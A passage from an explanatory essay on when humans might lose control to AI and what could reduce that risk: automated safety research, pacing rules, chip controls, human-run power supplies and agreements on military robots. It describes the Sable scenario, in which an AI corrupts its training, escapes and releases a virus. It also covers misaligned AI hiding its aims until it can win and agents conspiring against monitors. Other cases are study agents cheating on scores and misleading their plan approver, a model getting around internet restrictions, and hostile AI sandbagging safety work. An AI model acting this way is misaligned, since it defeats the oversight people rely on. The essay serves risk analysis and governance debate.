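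It is less clear that people would lose their influence if their AI systems were well aligned. Shulman pointed out to Patel that many people today could not defend themselves in a fight but are safe because institutions protect them. In a much more complicated future, an aligned AI could act as a person's lawyer, warn them about scams and advise them how to vote. People might direct AI much as a president can have the final say on science policy without understanding most of the science.

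Patel replied that this sounded like how people treat endangered species. Shulman thought the motivation differed. People protect wild animals without trying to give them what they want, such as regular meals, whereas aligned assistants would try to get what their users wanted.

Christiano described an economy close to the one that worries Kulveit and colleagues as a reasonably good outcome. In his example, he owns an index fund, and AI systems run the companies and compete with each other on behalf of people. He and Kulveit's team both expect AI to do most of the work, but they disagree about whether human owners and voters could keep AI working for them.

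Aligning each AI system with its user would not be enough to prevent loss of control, because every company could have an obedient AI and still face pressure to stop consulting people. Trade might not protect people either. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a less productive partner can still have something worth trading, but may not earn enough from it to live on. Horses, for example, could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their owners found it cheaper to replace them.

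The argument is convincing about the incentives but less convincing that the outcome is inevitable. Pensioners have a lot of political influence without working, although their countries depend on other people's work. Barak expects voters to force a response if AI causes widespread economic pain, as long as democracy survives, but he is less sure that it will. AIs working as officials would not resign or leak documents if a government ordered them to go after its opponents, so AI could remove one obstacle to authoritarian rule.

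### Superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think most of the danger comes from AI far beyond human ability. Barak summarises a scenario from their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an AI called Sable develops a desire to escape. It manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire and copies itself elsewhere. Then it creates a virus, and people who are desperate for a cure give it more computing power and physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, and eventually its robots or nanotechnology make the Earth uninhabitable.

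The case for this view starts from the claim that AI progress has no natural stopping point at human ability. Within about a year, Go programs went from losing against professionals to beating the best of them. A system that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person could do almost 200 years of thinking in a week, though its experiments would not speed up as much. If training had given it the wrong goals, more power would help it achieve nearly any of them.

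Earlier tests might not help much, because a misaligned system would have good reason to behave well until it could defeat people. However much people learned from weaker systems, they would eventually have to trust one that could defeat them, and they might not survive a mistake.

A common objection is that AI may pass through the human range more slowly. Chess programs took decades to go from beating amateurs to beating the world champion. If AI stayed near human level for several years, everyone would know that such systems existed, researchers could study misbehaviour in AI that was too weak to take over, and people would have AI help with safety and defence. One critic estimated that three years near human level would make takeover about a third as likely.

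Defenders reply that a slow approach would still end with an untested step. How dangerous that step is depends on what changes at the end. Suppose there are six important changes that nobody foresaw, and each has an independent chance of breaking the safety measures. With a 20% chance for each, the risk that at least one does so is

$$1-0.8^6 \approx 74\%.$$

With a 2% chance for each, the combined chance is about 11%. Engineers regularly build machines that work in places where nobody has tested them, so a new situation alone doesn't make failure likely. A new situation is much more worrying if the AI is deliberately behaving well until it can win.

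The critics therefore have a good case against describing superintelligence as something that suddenly appears in today's world, but they have not shown that years of near-human AI would be enough to prevent a loss of control. If those systems were hiding dangerous aims, people might spend those years giving them more power.

### Slow diffusion and time to correct mistakes

Narayanan's reasons for expecting AI to spread slowly are also reasons to expect less risk. If hospitals, banks and armies take many years to adopt a new system, people have time to discover its faults before they depend on it. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this delay the "diffusion gap" and defines it as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. The essay gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it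 is shorter than ten.

A long diffusion gap would slow gradual disempowerment, because companies and governments would still need people. It would do much less to prevent a loss of control in stage 2, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has it. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, would not slow them down.

Slow adoption also carries a risk. Christiano told Patel that if people held back from using AI while it kept improving, an escaped system that ignored their restrictions would have a growing advantage over them. For example, it could use AI to plan and fight a war while its opponents still relied on people.

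The best current argument that people would have time to correct their mistakes comes from Barak, who is not sceptical about rapid progress. He argues that today's models show "bounded misalignment". They misunderstand instructions, cheat and break rules, but usually in ways related to the task. They don't generally pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If this remains true, one AI system can monitor another with little danger that the two will conspire, and more monitoring will catch more failures. Barak expects to see warning signs if models start scheming, though he cannot rule out that they will.

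The Hugging Face investigation, published after his essay, is some evidence against the assumption about conspiracies, because agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated. But there is no evidence that an AI monitor joined them, so the incident should reduce confidence in AI monitoring but does not show that it is useless.

Having time to correct mistakes also doesn't mean people will use it well. Barak thinks that if AI turns out badly, the most likely explanation will be a "hot mess", with many causes and no single decisive failure. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, and data-centre construction slows. Companies save their scarce computing power for rich customers, which increases inequality. Then terrorists use AI in an attack, and the US government restricts the best models to national security and AI research. China starts a secret project of its own. Eventually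 one country believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

That story doesn't require a misaligned AI to plan a takeover. Barak compares it to the First World War, which grew into a four-year global conflict that none of the participants intended. He is still optimistic overall and expects the years around 2030 and after to be very good for humanity.

### Which disagreements remain

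The table shows when, on each view, humans would lose control, harm would occur and recovery would become impossible. The stages are approximate because most of these arguments were not written with the five stages in mind.

| Main source of risk | People lose control | Harm appears | Recovery becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | In stage 2, perhaps without noticing | Often not until stage 4 | During stage 4 |
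| Mild superintelligence | When capability outruns safety, probably in stage 2 | Soon afterwards or years later | When AI systems gain enough hard power |
| Gradual disempowerment | Little by little, mostly from stage 3 | As people become unable to get what they need | When people have too little power to reverse it |
| Superintelligence | Possibly in the laboratory, before any attack | Suddenly, once AI can win | At about the same time as the harm |
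| Slow diffusion with mistakes | In separate incidents | Throughout, usually on a limited scale | Only if the damage builds up or people respond badly |

Some of the disagreement about whether the risk is greatest at stage 2 or at superintelligence arises because Shulman's argument is mainly about when people would lose control, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe when people would die. Even in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, the AI, Sable, corrupts its training and escapes before it is powerful enough to destroy humanity. Someone could accept both accounts and conclude that researchers should concentrate on security during stage 2, although most of the deaths would come later.

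Loss of control could also be both gradual and sudden. Christiano told Patel that in his median bad scenario, people slowly lose their understanding of the world because AI systems write complicated code and trade mostly with each other. The failure itself may still be abrupt. Once something obviously bad happens, people either use the evidence to correct the AI or find that they can't, in which case the failures rapidly get worse.

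He thought people would probably fail to switch off dangerous AI at first because they would lose too much by doing so, rather than because the AI could physically stop them. A country at war could not safely turn off its robot army if it had no other way to defend itself. People might therefore be unable in practice to regain control while it was still physically possible. In that situation, competition between countries, which is central to gradual disempowerment, would also make a sudden takeover easier.

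It is unclear whether near-human AI systems would secretly want power. If they would, the period before superintelligence is dangerous, and good behaviour during it is weak evidence of safety. If not, people could learn a great deal from them and use them as monitors.

The disagreement about gradual disempowerment is also unresolved. Shulman thinks aligned AI could protect people who no longer do useful work, while Kulveit and colleagues think competition would weaken human influence even if every AI system did what its designers intended. Research on detecting hidden aims would help with Shulman's takeover scenario, but it could not show who is right about an economy that no longer needs people.

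### Monthly risk and total risk

A stage can be the most dangerous to live through without carrying the most risk in total. Let $h$ be the chance of losing control in any month, assuming people have kept control until then. Over $n$ months, the total chance is

$$1-(1-h)^n.$$

Suppose stage 2 lasts 12 months with a risk of 2% a month, and a later, milder period lasts 60 months with a risk of 0.5% a month. The two totals are

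$$1-0.98^{12} \approx 21.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-0.995^{60} \approx 26\%.$$

The milder period has a quarter of the monthly risk but lasts five times as long, so its total risk is higher. Its total risk would be lower if it lasted less than about 48 months.

People reach the later period only if they get through stage 2, which they have a 78.5% chance of doing. Measured from today, the later period therefore adds a risk of $0.785 \times 0.26 \approx 20.4\%$ to the 21.5% from stage 2, so the chance of losing control in either period is about 42%. The later period is slightly less risky than stage 2 when both are measured from today, but riskier when each is measured from its own start.

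A constant monthly risk may be misleading, because the risk in one month is probably related to the risk in the next. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI systems have dangerous aims, and a 10% monthly risk if they do. The risk in the first month is again 2%, but over a year it is only

$$0.2 \times (1-0.9^{12}) \approx 14\%.$$

However long the stage lasts, the total risk cannot exceed 20%, because control is not lost if the systems are safe. In that case, a long stage is less dangerous than the simple formula implies. But new models arrive throughout the transition, and each could bring new dangers. The formula also fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because people would lose a little influence each year rather than face a monthly chance of losing it all.

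### Published probabilities

Few published estimates divide the risk by stage, but Christiano's 2023 figures, which appear in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, do. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, with 15% from AI that people build and 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later. The 15% includes any takeover that happens before human intellectual labour is basically obsolete.

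If the first AI systems did not take over, the remaining risk would be $0.07/0.85 \approx 8\%$. About two-thirds of Christiano's total comes from the earlier part of the transition. This gives some support for concentrating on stages 1 and 2, but his first category is too broad to show whether the risk peaks during automated research or mild superintelligence.

Shulman's estimate of one in four or one in five, also from 2023, covers only takeovers by force or trickery. He left out futures in which people willingly share society with AI, and told Patel that some of these could be good. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, partly because he expected more time to prepare and had hoped for 40 or 50 years.

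Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Some published estimates of the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone are below 3%. Averaging these numbers would not help much, because they cover different outcomes and rest on different assumptions about what governments will do. Most estimates of takeover would also leave out gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose nearly all their influence without anyone taking it by force.

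## What could lower the risk during the transition

Those probabilities depend partly on what people do during the transition. Stage 2 may carry much of the risk, but it is also when people could first put millions of capable AI systems to work on safety research. In stage 1, AI systems cannot yet do enough of this work alone. By stage 5, their help might come too late, because people could no longer switch anything off.

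### Spending AI labour on safety

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Cotra discussed a safety plan that all the leading AI companies broadly share. When AI starts to automate AI research, a period she calls "crunch time", the companies would move much of their AI labour from making AI smarter to making it safer. AI systems would work on alignment, with each generation helping to align the next, and on defences against hacking and biological attacks. They would also help governments make better decisions.

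Cotra argues that AI could help make AI safe even if people don't fully trust it, because people have often used a new technology against the problems it caused. Cars helped criminals, for example, but they also helped the police. She worries less about the circularity of this approach than about time, because the window between automated AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence might last a year or less.

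The companies might also not follow through. At the time of the interview, none had said what fraction of its AI labour it would redirect, and the fraction matters a great deal. Suppose a company moves a share $s$ of its AI researchers to safety. Capability research slows down, which gives the safety researchers more time, so the total safety work they finish before dangerous AI arrives is proportional to

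$$\frac{s}{(1-s)^{\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ is again how strongly progress responds to effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, moving half the researchers produces 6.7 times as much safety work as moving a tenth of them, and stretches a one-year window to about 17 months. This assumes that the safety researchers have enough chips for their experiments and that no competitor overtakes the company in the meantime. The second assumption is the harder one to believe.

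### The automated-researcher study

The best evidence that AI can do some of this work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten common failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, and tested it on three to five public benchmarks. Then it read the other agents' results and tried again. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

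Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}.$$

A model that improved from 60% to 90% would close three-quarters of its gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall.

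According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on proposals. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. But on three of them, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

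The agents were also cheap. Five of them could work for 48 hours for $960, or about $4 an hour each, not counting the cost of the training chips. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

But the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers never saw results or had a chance to revise their proposals, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and the study reported the best. If all 150 were equally good, normally distributed noise alone would have made the top score about 2.6 standard deviations too high. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals averaged 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. The study shows that agents can search cheaply and persistently, but not that they have better ideas than experts who can test their own.

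A second experiment is closer to what companies would need in stage 2. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the same automated audit that produced the 65%. The two models were also almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, so the result is weak evidence about aligning a far more capable successor.

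A monitor found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some they tried to mislead the system that approved their plans. None of these attempts became a reported method. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 usually reveals it in its written reasoning, though future models might not.

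The most important limit is that every failure in the study already had benchmarks. The first version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which the later version usefully corrected by adding "well-characterized". If a model hid its aims from every test, the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only during days of work, which would make each attempt to fix them much slower. Capability research could then get ahead of alignment research.

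### Research that people cannot easily check

*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people might end up with bad safety research either because they miss mistakes in an honest system's work or because a scheming system deliberately supplies bad work. The essay suggests using agents for experiments with clear results, then using those experiments to develop better ways of judging the rest of the research. Agents have begun to do such experiments. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

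Shulman hoped that people could get alignment research even from hostile systems, which he called a second chance. This would be more realistic if training had partly succeeded. He told Patel that a system that wanted power but had a strong aversion to lying would find fewer takeover plans acceptable, so people could use it for longer.

This could fail if the systems held back their best ideas or hid errors in work that nobody could check. Shulman thought it relatively unlikely that they could keep holding back while training directly rewarded good work. That is reassuring for experiments with measurable results, but less so for theoretical arguments, where people might reward an argument that only looked good. His second chance is worth preparing for, but companies should not count on it.

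AI labour would also help some defences more than others. In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture and administer the vaccine. Even a million extra AI researchers in stage 2 would not remove the need to build vaccine factories. Cotra wants people to start slow projects of this kind before crunch time, which means in stage 1.

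Companies should also decide in stage 1 how much AI labour and computing power to give safety work, because by stage 2 they would be deciding during a race. Outsiders could then check whether they kept their word. Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, along with the share of code changes that AI systems both write and review, to show when crunch time is starting.

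It would be harder to tell whether the safety work was succeeding. Rising scores on benchmarks that the agents train against would be weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if agents found dangerous behaviour that researchers had secretly planted in a model, and if each new generation of models produced fewer unpleasant surprises.

### Slowing down in stage 2

People could also give safety research more time by slowing other AI development. Shulman argued that an intelligence explosion could take a few months, and that stretching it to one to three years would clearly be worthwhile if doing so averted a 10% risk of catastrophe. He saw competition as the only reason to hurry.

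Slowing the transition can also prolong exposure to risk. Stretching the 12-month stage in the earlier example to 36 months would lower its total risk only if the monthly risk fell from 2% to below about 0.67%. But if most of the risk comes with each new model rather than each month, a slower schedule adds little exposure and gives people three times as long to examine every model. It therefore makes most sense to slow the training and internal use of more capable models, rather than the use of AI in general.

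The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a letter in July called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Critics replied that the companies were naive about China and could stop the work themselves.

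AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a certain capability level. The group had earlier published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but it now suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the three steps he proposed. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

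Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press, so it gives little protection against a company that decides caution has become too expensive.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around its internet restrictions. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company said the pause had hurt it competitively.

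On November 30 Anthropic announced a pause of its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive phase of training, for its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He called a six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

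The pause is partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees will follow. It says it will extend the pause if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety work can go ahead. This is the closest any company has come to the numerical commitment missing from the crunch-time plan. If a new frontier model arrived every three months, the rule would keep the newest model off capability research about 15% of the time. Progress would slow by less than that, because older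 models could still do this research.

Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for models far more capable than their predecessors. If new models came out every three months, the wait would take up two-thirds to nearly all of the time before the next one. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or internal use of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He has not proposed values for these thresholds.

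Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, responded the same day by proposing to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limit would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to prove it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future to get it.

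According to a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI suggests measuring that limit by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. Perplexity is also a poor indicator of whether a model would deceive people. OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

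### Obstacles to pacing

If competitors agreed to slow down together, they might break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law that applied to every frontier company would avoid the problem, but Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, as has Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which profits from building the infrastructure for new models.

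Some critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. Their case gained support in October, when a draft bill the company was promoting in Congress leaked. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture usually takes years and happens in private, while people are debating AI regulation in public. The details still need scrutiny. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

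Companies could also slow down and still be unsafe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even the standards that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". If that is right, taking a few extra weeks to meet them would achieve very little.

Competition with China limits how much time US rules alone could add. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead if it alone slowed down by a year. US law might therefore add some months, but the one to three years that Shulman had in mind would probably require either an agreement with China or export controls that slowed Chinese companies by a similar amount.

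Pacing rules must be in force by the start of stage 2, before companies can use each model to build the next one quickly. January will be a small early test. It would be encouraging if Anthropic published the standard its next model had to meet and waited longer if the model fell short. If the company resumed on schedule without explaining what had improved, the delay would be much weaker evidence that pacing works.

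### Regulating the chip supply chain

Governments would need to catch companies that broke rules on AI development, and advanced chips are easier to track than ideas. Shulman thought the concentrated chip supply chain was protective mainly because it gave governments a chance to regulate AI before an intelligence explosion began. They could, for example, require a safety inspection before any company trained a model much larger than its predecessors. Chan and colleagues recommend closer oversight of data centres used to automate AI research, including ways to pause particular computing jobs.

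A fixed limit on computing power would get weaker as software improved. If the computation needed for a given result fell threefold a year, the same limit would allow nine times as much effective computation after two years. Automated research could make software improve much faster. This is a good reason to prefer capability thresholds, as Amodei does, but those depend on tests that a model might recognise as tests, so regulators would be safer using both capability thresholds and limits on computing power.

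The location of chips and factories also matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the supply chain across democratic countries, so that no small group can seize too much power. If each country controlled a different indispensable step, any of them could halt production for all, but they would lose this ability if every country built a complete supply chain of its own.

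Chip controls have a good chance of surviving economic pressure in stages 1 and 2, because building a rival supply chain takes years. In stages 3 and 4, AI systems could help an excluded country build one. The controls also need to start in stage 1, because chips that vanish from the records in 2026 could still be running in the early 2030s. One way to test the controls is to hide some chips and see whether inspectors find them.

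### Keeping people essential to the power supply

Governments could also require that people operate the power stations and switches that supply large data centres. At first this would be cheap. Suppose 200 people, each costing $150,000 a year, run the power supply for a data centre that uses one gigawatt. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the data centre's electricity would cost about $440 million a year, and the staff would add $30 million, or about 7%.

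The pressure to drop the requirement would grow in stage 4. If electricity production doubled every two years, the number of trained crews would have to double as well. A country that let robots do the work could expand faster, and its competitors might feel forced to follow. A rule for the largest data centres might survive, but one for every power station probably wouldn't.

Human workers are a safeguard only if the work physically depends on them. If robots can already run a power station, a crew that stays only because the law requires it offers little protection against AI systems that ignore the law. To stop a hidden takeover, the crew would also need information from sources the AI systems did not control, and clear authority to act on it.

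These arrangements must be in place before stage 4. Regular drills would show whether they worked. In each drill, a crew would disconnect a large data centre without help from AI, while hospitals, banks and water systems kept running. If officials always cancelled the drill because too much depended on the data centre, people would already have lost some control.

### Automated armed forces

Keeping human soldiers essential to the armed forces would help guard against ambitious leaders as well as misaligned AI, and off switches in data centres can't replace that check. Shulman pointed out that even dictators need a large coalition behind them, and that soldiers are less likely to shoot at protesters from their own population. Developers, however, might be able to give AI soldiers almost any loyalties they wanted.

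Military competition threatens human control of weapons more than economic savings do. A weapon that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that doesn't, so a country that kept people in charge of its weapons would worry about rivals that did not. Without an agreement, governments would probably abandon this safeguard before the other physical limits.

Suppose an agreement lowers a country's chance of losing power to AI by $\Delta$, but leaves a chance $q$ that a rival will cheat and defeat it. If its leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they gain from the agreement when

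$$\Delta > q.$$

Governments could accept a 5% chance of disastrous cheating if the agreement reduced the risk from AI by 10 percentage points, but not if it reduced the risk by only one point. Shulman expected this problem to get worse as safety measures improved, because governments tend to treat a risk of 1% or 0.1% as zero.

Clear evidence that AI systems were planning a takeover would make it easier for governments to agree. Each would see a larger risk and have more reason to believe that the other side took it seriously. Experiments that expose AI systems' hidden aims would therefore help diplomats as well as engineers. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries start by sharing information about incidents, which requires much less trust than giving up weapons.

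An agreement on robots would need to cover the factories that make them and the software that controls them. Counting military robots would not be enough, because AI systems could also use industrial ones, and factories could add more quickly. If carmakers had converted half their capacity and were making 45 million robots a year, they could produce a million in about eight days. The agreement would have to start by stage 3, before the big build-out.

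Repeated inspections would let rival countries respond to each other's small violations before they became decisive. The best sign that inspections worked would be inspectors regularly visiting robot factories in rival countries and finding violations the owners had planted to test them. Promises to keep a human in charge would provide much less assurance, because a software update could change who was in charge overnight.
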